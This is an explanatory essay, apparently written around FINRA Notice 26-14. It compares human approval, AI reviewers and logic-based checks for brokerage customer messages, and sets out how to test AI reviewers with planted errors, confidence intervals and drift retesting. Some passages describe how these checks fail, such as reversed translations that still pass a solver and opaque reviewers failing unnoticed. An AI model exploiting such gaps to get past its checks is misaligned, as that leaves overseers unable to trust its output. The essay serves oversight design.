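Neither percentage shows how many violations the lexicon missed. Finding 350 violations is a recall of 70% if the day's messages contained 500, but only 7% if they contained 5,000. A firm could estimate the number missed by having people read a random sample of messages that raised no alert, although the sample would have to be very large because violations are so rare.

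An older figure, that 99.99% of alerts are false, comes from a survey by the accounting and consulting firm PwC. Informa Connect's *Market abuse and surveillance* (2019) includes PwC's own account of the survey. Seventeen banks raised more than 40 million alerts worldwide in a year, on trades as well as electronic messages. The 99.99% covers only their 11 million alerts in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, where about one in 12,000 led to a report of suspicious activity to a regulator. It therefore counts an alert as false whenever the bank didn't file a report, even if the alert exposed a breach of the bank's own policy. NICE Actimize's white paper gives the percentage right after the worldwide total without mentioning the region, so it seems to apply to all 40 million alerts.

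Another survey is less bleak. Lambert (2025), in *Survey Sees Compliance "Alert Fatigue"*, reports that 70% of respondents from 20 banks and broker-dealers had false-positive rates above 25%. Many of them could still have rates above 90%, but the result suggests that some firms do far better.

False alerts take up a lot of reviewers' time, even if the percentages are rough. At two minutes each, 7,000 alerts would take 233 hours, a day's work for about 29 people. Reviewers and managers in the A-Team survey said they spent 40% to 60% of their time on alerts that turned out to be harmless, and one wanted to "delete all lexicons". The same survey describes a firm that used a language model to cut its alerts from about 900,000 to 16,000. Neither A-Team Insight nor Saifr says how many real violations were among the roughly 884,000 alerts removed, so the figure shows that the workload fell but not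 how well the model detects violations.

### Turning a policy into logic

A newer reply to these objections is that rules can handle meaning if software first translates the message into formal logic. In August 2025 Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, put a product of this kind, Automated Reasoning checks, on general sale. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by AWS employees, explains how it works.

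In preparation, a language model reads each policy document once and turns it into variables and rules. For Air Canada's policy, it might create one variable for whether the customer has already travelled, another for whether the customer may claim the bereavement fare, and a rule that a customer who has already travelled may not claim it. The firm's experts can read the rules in structured English, test them and correct them.

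When a chatbot then drafts an answer, language models translate it into the same variables. They separate the facts that the answer assumes from the conclusion it draws. If the policy's rules are *M*, the assumed facts *P* and the conclusion *C*, a solver, a program that tests whether logical conditions can all be true together, returns one of three main verdicts:

- valid, if *M* and *P* together imply *C*;
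- invalid, if *M* and *P* together imply that *C* is false;
- satisfiable, if they imply neither, so that the answer may be right or wrong depending on facts it leaves out.

The solver would deduce that an answer is invalid if it tells a customer to claim the reduced fare after flying. Anyone can repeat the deduction and get the same result.

The method is most impressive when several conditions interact. An and colleagues give the example of a park with a low-season price, a discount for older visitors, a processing fee, credits that visitors can buy below face value, and a 10% tax. A chatbot tells an older visitor with $35.40 that this isn't enough. Paying entirely in cash would cost $35.75, so the answer looks right. But the solver finds that a visitor who buys $15 of credits for $9 pays just under $35.34, so the visitor has enough, and it returns "satisfiable". Two Anthropic models from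 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, accepted the chatbot's answer.

A model has to do the translation because people can express one condition in many ways. "I flew last week", "I'm back from the funeral" and "the trip is behind me" all mean that the customer has travelled. A fixed list of phrases would fail here, as the lexicon did on the fund email. The solver works only on the variables it receives. Air Canada's actual chatbot said that a traveller could claim within 90 days, so the solver could have found the contradiction only if the translating model had recognised that this allows claims after travel.

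### The 99% claim and the errors that remain

In *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), AWS claims "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". It repeated the "up to 99% accuracy" claim in June 2026, in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). "Up to" describes a best case, and AWS doesn't identify the test that produced the number in its longer launch post, *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025).

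An and colleagues at AWS tested the system three times on each of 563 answers to questions about written policies. They had made most of the faulty answers by altering correct ones, for instance by removing a necessary condition. The policies had been translated automatically, and nobody had corrected the translations.

| | Not approved | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty answers | 548 | 10 | 558 |
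| Sound answers | 962 | 169 | 1,131 |

The system caught about 98% of the faulty answers, approving only ten, but it also approved only 15% of the sound ones. Overall, 42.4% of its verdicts were correct. In the same test, an ordinary AI reviewer that had to reach the same verdict three times approved about twice as many sound answers and three times as many faulty ones.

An and colleagues emphasise a soundness of 99.4%, where soundness is 100% minus wrong approvals as a share of all decisions. This is an odd measure to rely on, because a system that approves nothing scores 100%, and if only 1% of answers are faulty, a system that approves everything scores 99%. The researchers acknowledge that the measure rewards abstention and report others beside it. They defend the low approval rate by arguing that a firm can rewrite an unapproved answer or pass it to a person, while a false approval may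 harm customers. In a trial with policies from six businesses, three rounds of rewriting raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%, as judged by the same system. A firm with thousands of chats a day would still have to handle more than half of the answers some other way.

Having experts correct the rules helps. For the airline Ryanair's refund policy, experts spent several hours correcting the translation into logic. In 62 test cases, wrong approvals fell from two to none, and the share of sound answers that the system approved rose from 25% to 45.5%. This evidence is encouraging but thin, because only about a third of the cases were new to the experts. Logic also can't resolve ambiguity in the policy itself. One sentence offers a possible refund after a delay of at least five hours but doesn't make clear whether passengers who travelled anyway qualify. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of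 Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) warns that a model translating an ambiguous requirement may silently commit to one reading, which the solver will then enforce on every message.

Some wrong translations also produce the expected verdict. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a translation that reverses "greater than" to "less than". If the solver checks only whether the conditions can be met, it may return "yes" for both versions, since some durations are above five hours and some are below. Both answers are correct, but the reversed version describes a different policy.

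AWS reduces such errors by having three models translate each answer and, by default, requiring all three to agree. In the main test, this cut wrong approvals from 27 to 10 but also cut correct approvals from 317 to 169. Requiring agreement does not help when all three models misread a sentence in the same way. It also adds to the delay, which averages 5 to 15 seconds per answer, so the method is slower than an ordinary rule.

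Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett propose translating the logic back into ordinary language and then into logic again, and checking that the two logical versions match (*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*). Singh and colleagues found that a round-trip check did little better than chance at recognising their deceptive translations, scoring 0.578 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. A model they trained to compare each translation with the original text scored 0.961 on a larger test. They ran the comparison themselves, so it needs independent confirmation. If it holds up, the best available check on the translation is another AI reviewer.

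Even a perfect translation would cover only what the policy's variables describe. AWS's documentation, *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, gives the example of a student who says they can hand in homework late because they have a fake doctor's note. The system may judge this valid if no variable records whether the note is fake. The same problem would arise with "can't really lose money" if the firm's policy had variables for fees and returns but none for promises about loss. According to the documentation, the checks also support only American English and return findings without blocking anything, so the firm has to build the step that stops a message.

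*PL-Guard* (2026) describes a similar division of labour, in which a model estimates how likely a text is to have certain properties and a logic program applies the policy to those estimates. The system let through fewer unsafe answers than a model judging alone, but refused more harmless requests.

Logic gives its firmest guarantees when the input isn't prose. *LEANGUARD* (2026) applies mathematical proofs to the actions an AI agent takes through other software, and its guarantees depend on the formal specification and the trusted data it receives. An airline could use such a check on refunds, taking the travel date from its booking system instead of from the customer's words. The airline could then be confident that no automatic payment breaks the rules as written, though its chatbot might still tell the customer something else.

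## The case for keeping a person as the final reviewer

Software can check an airline's refund payments because a refund depends on a few recorded facts. A statement such as "You can't really lose money" is a problem because of how customers will interpret it. Supporters of human final review argue that judging such a statement requires someone who understands the readers, can foresee the harm and will be accountable for the result. At American brokerages, the principal already has this role.

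### What a person knows that the message leaves out

Financial slang often isn't literal. "That fund got killed last year" may mean that the fund lost a lot of money or that its manager closed it. This is the reason for the request to FINRA, mentioned earlier, that ambiguous or slang-heavy messages go to a qualified person by default. The request included no test results, and slang alone is probably a weak reason for human review now. Language models learn from vast amounts of informal writing, and a current model can usually work out such a phrase from the rest of the conversation.

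Sending ambiguous messages to a person by default also requires something to recognise that a message is ambiguous. If an AI reviewer does this, a phrase that it confidently misreads will never reach the person.

A better reason for keeping a person as the final reviewer is that they may know relevant facts that aren't in the email. A principal may know that most of the fund's customers are retired, that the adviser who asked for the email has promised too much before, and that the fund nearly suspended withdrawals in the spring. A firm could add some of this to the AI reviewer's instructions, but somebody would have to realise beforehand that it mattered. A principal who is unsure about a sentence can also ring the adviser and ask what it was supposed to mean.

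Even deciding which messages are risky may require someone to read them. Matt Collins, who broadly supports FINRA's proposal, asks in his comment on Notice 26-14 whether a firm must review every podcast, video or AI-generated item to put it in the right risk category, or may rely on a documented sampling method. A firm that classifies messages by type without reading them, for instance by treating all newsletters as low risk, will misclassify any newsletter in which the AI has included a recommendation.

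### Someone to hold responsible

FINRA can fine, suspend or bar a principal, but not a model. The firm is liable for a misleading email whichever of them approves it, so a principal's signature mainly changes the incentives of one employee. A principal who could lose their career has a good reason to refuse when a sales manager wants the email sent by noon, and an examiner who later asks why it went out has a particular person to question.

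The International Council for Derivative Trading, which issues credentials to people who work in derivatives markets, develops this argument in its comment on the notice (ICFDT, 2026). It argues that the author of a conventional message is also the person accountable for it, but authorship of an AI-generated message is spread across a model, a prompt, a template and a validation step, so the only person whose qualifications a firm can meaningfully assess is whoever signed off. The council wants FINRA to confirm that its risk factor about the preparer's qualifications applies to the person who performed or supervised the validation, and it wants firms to record who that was. The council discloses that it would benefit from a rule that gives weight to credentials.

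The council nevertheless supports ending mandatory advance approval, which suggests that the argument from accountability doesn't require a person to read every message. The person who "supervised the validation" could have tested the software in January and read none of the emails it approved in June. That person is accountable, but hasn't looked at the fund email. According to IT Brew, Randich, FINRA's chief information officer, wants firms to have accountable people who look at the results, the models and the processes that are moving to AI, and to keep humans in the loop "where appropriate". He expects this to matter more as AI systems act more autonomously, but a firm could also satisfy him without having anyone read every message.

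State securities regulators have been more cautious about loosening FINRA's rules. In response to FINRA's 2025 request for comment on the modern workplace, their association, the North American Securities Administrators Association (NASAA, 2025), argued that any modernization should be "narrow and targeted" and put investor protection first. In September 2026, state regulators asked for closer monitoring, as Corso reported. That monitoring could accompany either rule, so the request supports caution more clearly than it supports having a principal approve each message.

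For accountability to protect customers, the accountable person also needs time to read the emails. A principal who must approve a thousand emails in an eight-hour shift has under 30 seconds for each. The firm could blame that principal for the fund email, but the principal would have had little chance of stopping it.

### What FINRA finds after a principal has approved

In Notice 26-14, FINRA reports how many retail communications firms had to file from 2023 to 2025 and what share its staff judged noncompliant. These figures are relevant to how well principals review communications.

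| Filings | Number | Noncompliant |
|---|---|---|
| Filed after first use | 172,898 | 10% |
| Filed before first use | 4,501 | 24% |
| First-year filings by new firms (part of the 4,501) | 1,295 | 69% |

If firms followed the rule requiring approval before filing, principals had approved all of the roughly 17,000 noncompliant messages in the first row, and customers could already see the messages when FINRA's staff began to read them.

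New firms filed 889 of the roughly 1,080 noncompliant messages that make up the 24%. Among the other 3,206 filings before first use, about 6% were noncompliant, compared with 10% of filings after first use. FINRA takes the high first-year rate as a sign that its review of new firms is useful. The rate also suggests that a principal can be qualified and still not know how FINRA applies the content standards. Feedback from FINRA's staff may well teach principals this, but the notice has no figures for the same firms in later years.

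The 10% figure is the share of approved messages that were faulty, not the share of faults that principals missed. Calculating their recall, the share of faults they caught, also requires knowing how many faulty drafts they rejected, which FINRA doesn't know. Suppose 10 of 100 approved messages were faulty. The principals' recall would be 50% if they had rejected another 10 faulty drafts and 90% if they had rejected 90, and FINRA's data are compatible with both.

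The filings aren't a random sample of brokers' messages either. FINRA counted only the filings its rules require. About 150,000 of the 172,898 filed after first use concerned investment companies, such as mutual funds, so the 10% mostly reflects fund marketing. It also mostly reflects large filers, because the 593 firms in the data filed an average of 299 communications each, but half filed eight or fewer.

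FINRA uses "noncompliant" for any filing that doesn't fully comply, including those with only technical violations. An email that promises customers they can't lose money therefore counts the same as one with a minor formal defect, and FINRA doesn't report what proportion of violations are serious or technical.

Finally, FINRA's staff decide whether a message is fair and balanced, and a competent principal may disagree with them. Commenters had earlier raised the issue of how consistent the staff's reviews are, and FINRA now asks firms whether its review letters are "useful, accurate and material". Some of the 10% may therefore be disagreements between two qualified readers. FINRA could separate these from oversights by giving the same messages to several of its reviewers, without telling them the first verdict, and seeing how often they agree.

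The figures still make it hard to treat a principal's approval as close to a guarantee, especially since principals presumably take some care with messages they know the regulator will read. They don't show whether an AI reviewer would have done better, which somebody could find out only by running one on the same filings.

### Doctors checking AI-written replies

Experiments can measure what FINRA's data can't, because researchers who plant the errors know how many there are. The experiments most similar to reviewing customer emails come from medicine. Many hospitals and clinics let patients message their doctors through an online portal, and some now use a language model to draft the replies. The doctor can send the draft unchanged, edit it or start again.

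In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro et al., 2025), 20 practising primary care doctors answered simulated patient messages with the help of AI drafts. The researchers had planted errors in four of the drafts. On average, the doctors missed about two-thirds of these errors and sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts unedited.

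The two figures measure different failures. Some doctors edited a faulty draft but left the error in place, perhaps because they were improving the tone or shortening the text. A firm that counts edits as evidence of careful review would treat these reviews as careful. In the fund email, a principal might soften the greeting and fix a comma but leave the 8.2% return uncorrected.

The study was small, with twenty doctors and four errors, and the doctors may have been less careful because a mistake in the simulation could not harm a real patient. But they were qualified, were reviewing text in their own field, and were responsible for the reply. Supporters of human review expect it to work under these conditions.

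*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies from 2023 to 2025. In the live pilots, doctors used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit the ones they used, so they were clearly not approving every draft. But most of the 35 studies used simulated or de-identified messages, and researchers commonly measured how much the text changed and how long it was. Researchers can't tell from either measure how many errors remained in the replies that patients received.

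Clinicians at one non-English-speaking hospital relied more heavily on the drafts. According to *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, they chose the draft as a template in 58% of cases. Those who used more than a tenth of the draft kept about 86% of its wording in the final message. They may have kept so much because the drafts were good, because they didn't check them closely, or some of both. The researchers didn't plant errors in the drafts, so the retention figure can't distinguish between these explanations.

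One finding from the same study favours the human reviewers. Clinicians who used a draft spent less time writing but more time reading before they acted, and their total time in the inbox was about the same. They may have spent the extra time checking, or they may simply have had more to read, because AI drafts tend to be longer than doctors' own replies. If careful checking uses up the time that drafting saves, a brokerage can't expect its principals to approve far more messages just because AI wrote them.

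### Accepting a machine's suggestion

Doctors sometimes miss errors in text written without AI, so the planted-error study alone doesn't show that the AI caused the misses. One possible cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard breast-imaging scale. Beside each image, the radiologists saw a rating that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen it. The first ten ratings were all correct, so that the radiologists would come to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

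| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were correct, the three groups of radiologists did almost equally well, so a manager who saw only those cases would have had no reason to prefer the most experienced group. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still got more than half of the ratings wrong.

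The table doesn't show how the radiologists would have rated the same images without a suggestion. The suggestions were also wrong in 30% of the later cases, which may be far from a real product's error rate. *Augmentation or erosion?* therefore treats the comparison of each radiologist's own ratings as strong evidence that the bias exists, but warns against applying the percentages to practice.

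A principal who reviews the fund email after an AI reviewer is in a similar position. If the screen shows "no issues found" above the email, the principal reads it with an answer already in mind. Some trust in that answer is justified. With the reviewer from earlier examples, which has 80% recall and a 10% false-alert rate, the chance that a message is faulty falls from 10% before the AI check to about 2.4% after a pass. But the principal's job is to find the faulty messages that the AI passed.

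Fluent writing may have a similar effect even without a verdict, because it can make a model's answer seem more certain than it is. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this concern plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

### Missing what is rare

People also tend to miss faults that they seldom see, even without a machine to mislead them, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for a tool in pictures of overlapping objects, a task designed to resemble baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The tools were equally easy to see in both cases, but volunteers who rarely found one gave up the search sooner.

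Searching a picture for a wrench is different from reading an email for an implied promise, so the 7% and 30% figures can't be assumed to apply to principals. But the habit of stopping early could easily carry over. A principal who has read 300 sound emails in a row may start to skim and easily overlook a missing disclosure.

For this reason, a good AI filter can make the person behind it worse at catching faults. Suppose a firm sends 1,000 messages, 100 of them faulty, and an AI reviewer holds back those it flags and passes the rest to a principal for final approval. With 80% recall and a 10% false-alert rate, it passes 830 messages, 20 of them faulty. With 98% recall and the same false-alert rate, it passes 812, two of them faulty. In the second case, a principal who reads 100 messages a day would see a faulty one about every four days, compared with ten a day without the filter.

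The remaining faults are also likely to be harder to find. A filter removes the obvious ones first, such as a wrong return or a missing disclosure, so the principal has to catch subtler ones, such as a sentence that only sounds like a promise. Even a perfectly attentive reader would find a smaller share of the subtler faults.

Whether the firm ends up better off depends on how much the principal's recall falls. In the following table, all the rates are invented.

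| | Faulty messages that reach the principal | Principal's recall | Faulty messages that go out |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100 | 80% | 20 |
| Filter with 80% recall, principal as alert as before | 20 | 80% | 4 |
| Filter with 80% recall, principal less alert | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| Filter with 50% recall, principal less alert | 50 | 50% | 25 |

A firm that multiplies the two miss rates together will expect the second row and may get the third. It sends out 10 faulty messages instead of 4, which is disappointing but still half as many as without the filter. The last row is worse than having no filter. If *r* is the filter's recall, *h* the principal's recall behind the filter and *h*₀ the principal's recall alone, the filter does harm when

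(1 − *r*)(1 − *h*) > 1 − *h*₀.

With *r* at 50% and *h*₀ at 80%, this happens once *h* drops below 60%. A filter with recall of at least *h*₀ can't make the total worse on this measure, however inattentive the principal becomes, so the danger comes from a mediocre filter that people trust as if it were good.

Human review is also harder to justify when the filter is excellent. If the filter catches 98% of faulty messages, the principal reads 812 messages to find the two it missed, and may catch only one. At three minutes a message, that takes about 40 hours. Some firms would accept a week's work to stop one misleading email about a complicated product, but few would do so for a newsletter.

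A firm can have the principal read only the messages that the AI reviewer flags, as Hoyle recommends. In the 80% example, nearly half of those messages are faulty, and people find faults more reliably when they are this common. But the principal is then no longer the final reviewer of the other 830 messages.

### Keeping the reviewer alert

Defenders of human review can answer that these are failures of badly organised review, and that a firm can correct them.

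One remedy is to plant test errors. Airports already do this in baggage screening, using software that adds images of weapons to the X-rays of real bags. A brokerage could put 50 messages with known faults among 1,000 ordinary ones that contain two real faults. The principal would have 5% more messages to read, but the share of faulty messages would rise from 0.2% to about 5%, which would give the principal a reason to keep looking. The firm could also estimate the principal's recall (the share of faulty messages caught), which can't be calculated from FINRA's figures. If the principal caught 40 of the 50, the estimated recall would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 67% to 89%.

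The planted faults have to resemble real ones. Any principal will catch "guaranteed 20% returns", and a high score on faults that obvious would only make the firm overconfident. Somebody has to keep inventing new faults as the generator and the products change, and the software must reliably remove the planted messages before anything goes to customers.

A workload limit addresses a different cause. If careful reading takes three minutes a message, a principal can read 20 messages an hour and perhaps 100 in a day with breaks. A firm could cap daily reviews at that number and investigate approvals that take ten seconds. A cap doesn't address the rarity of faulty messages, because the hundredth sound email is dull at any pace. When volume exceeds the cap, a visible queue forms, and the firm must hire more principals, send fewer messages or, as FINRA proposes, decide which ones can go out without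 a person's approval.

The most direct way to counter automation bias is to have the principal read the fund email and record a decision before seeing the AI reviewer's verdict. The radiologists in Dratsch's study, by contrast, saw the AI's suggestion while they were forming their own view. A principal might still abandon a correct judgment after seeing the verdict, so the firm could send disagreements to a second person instead of letting the principal quietly switch.

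Separate judgments also allow a rough estimate of how many faulty messages both reviewers missed. Suppose the principal finds 60 faulty messages and the AI reviewer finds 70, with 50 on both lists, so together they have found 80. If the two make their mistakes independently, the estimated total is 60 × 70 / 50 = 84, which means both missed about four. If they tend to miss the same faults, the true number is higher. The calculation would be useless if the principal had seen the AI verdicts first, because those verdicts could influence the principal's own and change how much the lists overlap.

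Hiding the AI reviewer's verdict from the principal saves no reading time, however, because the principal still has to read every message. That removes most of a busy firm's reason to buy an AI reviewer. Hiding the verdict suits messages that a person would have read anyway, such as an email promoting a complex fund to thousands of retired customers.

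## The case for supervising the system instead of each message

A principal can carefully read one email that goes to thousands of retired customers, but if a generator writes a slightly different email for each of them, the principal has thousands to read. Supporters of supervising the system want the firm to instead approve what the emails share: the model, its prompt, the documents it draws on and the limits on what it may write.

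A data scientist who works on financial models argues this position clearly in the comment on Notice 26-14 that called reading one message in ten thousand "theater." Writing in a personal capacity, the data scientist asks for four controls. Before using a generator, a firm would test it for faults that Rule 2210 forbids, such as misleading performance claims and missing risk disclosures. It would keep checking live messages for the same faults and decide in advance which results require someone to step in. It would send high-risk messages to a person and sample the rest. Finally, people independent of the department that uses the generator would assess it and document its known failings for examiners.

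Suppose the fund email came from a prompt that tells the generator to reassure nervous investors. A principal who stops the email has dealt with only that message, but someone who tests the prompt on 200 invented customers before launch might find a similar promise in 30 of the drafts and could then change the instruction that causes it.

The proposal is less radical than the word "theater" suggests. A person would still review messages that contain performance claims or discuss complex products, so a principal would still read the fund email. Sampling would replace individual approval mainly for messages such as a newsletter about the firm's new offices.

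### How banks supervise their models

The four controls come from model risk management, which banks have long applied to their statistical models. For a model that predicts which borrowers will default, the developers write down its purpose and test it on past loans that they didn't use to build it. Validators then examine its assumptions and data, compare it with other models and record its limits, such as kinds of borrower that were rare in the data. Once the model is in use, the bank compares its predictions with actual defaults. If the model predicted that 3% of borrowers would default and 6% did, the bank may adjust it, rebuild it or stop relying on it.

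Throughout this process, the people who built the model need critics with relevant expertise, enough independence to stay objective and enough standing in the bank to bring about changes. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) calls this "effective challenge".

The Federal Reserve and two other federal bank regulators issued this guidance, known as SR 26-2, on 17 April 2026. As the commenter says, it replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance, but a footnote excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions on their own) because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". SR 26-2 therefore doesn't cover the generators he wants firms to supervise this way.

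SR 26-2 applies to banks, mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets, and not to broker-dealers as such. The regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. The guidance is also looser than the commenter's summary. Validation "generally" comes before first use, but a bank with an urgent need may start using a model before validating it if it takes extra care. The regulators also care more about how rigorous a validation is than where the validators sit in the organisation.

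Fixed rules fall outside SR 26-2's definition of a model, so a bank wouldn't have to treat a lexicon as one. An AI reviewer built on a general-purpose language model is generative AI, which the guidance also excludes. A guard model that only sorts text into allowed and not allowed might count as non-generative AI, which the guidance does cover, though the regulators don't discuss such tools.

General expectations about risk management still apply to the excluded systems, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out. By mid-2026, examiners were raising AI in every routine bank examination, according to Tolomia (2026), who cites a Reuters report.

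### The nearest institutional support

On 4 November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a framework to help its examiners assess generative and agentic AI. The OCC's announcement, *Super Intelligence* (2026), uses the federal government's new term for artificial intelligence. The framework imposes no new requirements on banks, but it is the institutional position closest to the commenter's.

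The OCC (2026) suggests that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, regardless of how sophisticated the software is. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) explains that a bank may also state an AI system's limits in terms that it can test. "Never quotes a fee that is missing from the current price list" can be tested, because one such fee shows that the system has broken the limit, whereas "helps customers with their accounts" is too vague. The OCC adds that a bank may treat activity outside the approved purpose as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable. A chatbot approved only for questions about fees would therefore fail if it gave sensible investment advice.

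According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), examples in the OCC's framework place customer communications initiated by an AI agent in the second-highest of four risk tiers. Higher-consequence uses may warrant more direct human oversight, so the framework only partly supports ending human review of individual messages. The OCC itself used AI to help prepare the framework, and a person reviewed, edited and approved the text.

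### Testing the AI reviewer

An AI reviewer that decides which messages go out is one of the firm's controls and needs testing as much as the generator does. The compliance-technology consultant who commented on Notice 26-14 makes the same point, warning that an opaque reviewer could fail unnoticed while the firm formally complied with the rule.

An AI reviewer is harder to validate than a model of loan defaults because the firm often doesn't learn when it was wrong. Borrowers eventually repay or default, but a customer who receives a misleading email may never complain. The firm therefore has to plant errors, as it might to test a principal. A useful test set would include every type of error, with similar but sound messages beside the faulty ones:

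| Type of error | Planted fault | Sound message for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| False fact | The fund has a guarantee that doesn't exist | The fund has a feature that its prospectus confirms |
| Outdated figure | Last year's fee, which has since risen | Last year's fee, which hasn't changed |
| Missing disclosure | A fund promotion without its risk warning | A notice of office hours, which needs no warning |
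| Implied promise | "Your savings are safe with us" | "No fund can promise that your savings are safe" |
| Wrong application of a policy | A fee waiver for a customer who doesn't qualify | The same waiver for a customer who does |

Each faulty message should contain only one error, so that catching one error can't hide a failure to catch another. Two qualified people should agree that each error is real, and the staff who write the reviewer's prompt shouldn't see the test messages. Otherwise they may tune the prompt to those messages and learn little about how it handles others.

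A firm can run this test on a vendor's reviewer without seeing its code. The Federal Reserve gives similar advice for conventional models in SR 26-2. It acknowledges that vendors may withhold code and data, but still considers it sound practice for banks to check how well the product performs.

### What 90 out of 100 leaves unknown

Suppose the reviewer catches 90 of 100 planted errors. Its measured recall is 90%, but another 100 errors of the same kinds would probably give a slightly different result. A common way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval. For measured recall *p* and *n* planted errors, its ends are

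(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 0.9 and *n* = 100, the interval runs from about 83% to 94%. If a firm sends 2,000 faulty messages a month, the reviewer might miss about 110 of them or about 350, and the test can't distinguish between these possibilities.

More planted errors narrow the interval, but only slowly:

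| Planted errors | Caught | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 70% to 97% |
| 100 | 90 | 83% to 94% |
| 400 | 360 | 87% to 93% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 88% to 92% |

A reviewer with high overall recall can also do poorly on one type of error. If the 100 errors include 20 of each type and all ten misses are implied promises, the reviewer caught only half of those promises. The interval for that type runs from 30% to 70%. Even for the four types where it caught all 20, recall could be as low as 84%. A firm that wants to measure recall for each type needs perhaps 100 examples of each, or 500 faulty messages instead of 100.

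A result of 90 out of 100 does not measure false alerts, so the test set also needs messages without problems.

All these intervals assume that the planted errors are a random sample of the faults the firm wants to catch.

### Records and explanations

The firm should record which version of the reviewer judged each message, where a version includes the model, the prompt, the written policy and the threshold. For the fund email, the record would also contain the text, the source documents the reviewer used, the scores, the action taken and the name of anyone who overruled the verdict.

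Suppose the firm discovers in June that a change to the prompt on 3 March made the reviewer overlook missing disclosures. With good records, the firm can find and recheck every message that the faulty version passed, then work out which customers received a misleading email. According to Legal 500, the OCC suggests that banks do something similar after an AI failure by identifying everyone affected, assessing the harm to each person and independently verifying that the remedy is complete.

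Some brokerages would struggle to supervise their AI systems. PYMNTS's *FINRA Flags Gaps in Oversight as Gen AI Expands Across Financial Operations* describes firms that couldn't clearly explain which generative models they were using. When vendors updated models, firms didn't consistently reassess the risk or revise their supervisory procedures.

Records also help a firm explain a verdict to an examiner. An AI reviewer can write a reason for its verdict, but the model generates that reason in the same way as any other text, and the reason may not describe what led to the verdict.

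The firm can get better evidence by running the fund email through the same version again with only "can't really lose money" removed. If the score for an implied promise falls from 0.85 to 0.10, the phrase probably caused the verdict. Once the vendor withdraws that version, the firm can no longer run this test and has to rely on its stored records and earlier test results.

### Retesting for drift

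A reviewer's performance can change over time, which is called drift. The obvious cause is an update to the vendor's model, but an article on Mondaq about AI at broker-dealers and investment advisers lists several others, including changes to prompts, user behaviour, document stores and connected software. For example, a new layout for the price list could stop the reviewer from finding the current fees, even if the model is unchanged.

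The firm should therefore retest after any change it knows about, and at regular intervals in case it has missed one. It can also ask its vendor for advance notice of changes. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"* lists this notice among the contract terms the OCC encourages banks to consider.

Small test sets make drift hard to recognise. Suppose the reviewer catches 90 of 100 errors before an update and 84 of the same 100 afterwards. The new version misses eight errors that the old one caught and catches two that the old one missed. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2 would occur about 11% of the time, so the decline may be due to chance. With 1,000 errors, the same proportions would give a split of 80 to 20, which would very rarely occur by chance.

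A firm shouldn't necessarily wait for proof, because customers may receive faulty messages in the meantime. It could decide in advance to return to the old version, or send more messages to human reviewers, whenever recall falls by five percentage points. For performance figures, where a miss could be expensive, a single new failure might justify an investigation. Such thresholds will sometimes cause false alarms, but these do little harm if the old version is still available.

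### Can a firm ever finish validating?

The same prompt can produce different outputs, which undermines tests that expect the same input to give the same result. Mondaq adds that there is often no single correct answer. According to the OCC's framework, as reported in Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), validating a system once may also not be enough when models, prompts or vendors' products keep changing.

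Supporters can reply that a firm needs to know how often a system fails, not to predict every output. The firm can run each test message ten times and count the failures. If the AI reviewer catches an implied promise in only six of ten runs, the firm can't rely on a single verdict for similar messages. The firm can also vary the wording. The OCC encourages tests of whether a system responds differently to similar prompts, according to National Law Review. Validation of ordinary bank models isn't complete either, and SR 26-2 accepts that substantial risk can remain after rigorous work.

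Repeated runs are a good way to deal with random variation, but they don't make the test set more varied. A firm that runs 100 messages ten times has 1,000 verdicts on the same 100 messages. It still knows little about how the AI reviewer handles wording that nobody thought to include.

Planted errors have the same limitation. Changing 6.2% to 8.2% creates an isolated fault, whereas a real email might give the correct return but compare it with an unsuitable index. The firm can make its tests more realistic by using drafts that principals rejected, customers' complaints and problems that FINRA raised in its reviews, but these are all faults that somebody noticed. To find the others, people still have to sample the messages that the reviewer passed, as they would with a lexicon. If 0.2% of those messages are faulty, reading 1,000 would reveal about two faulty ones.

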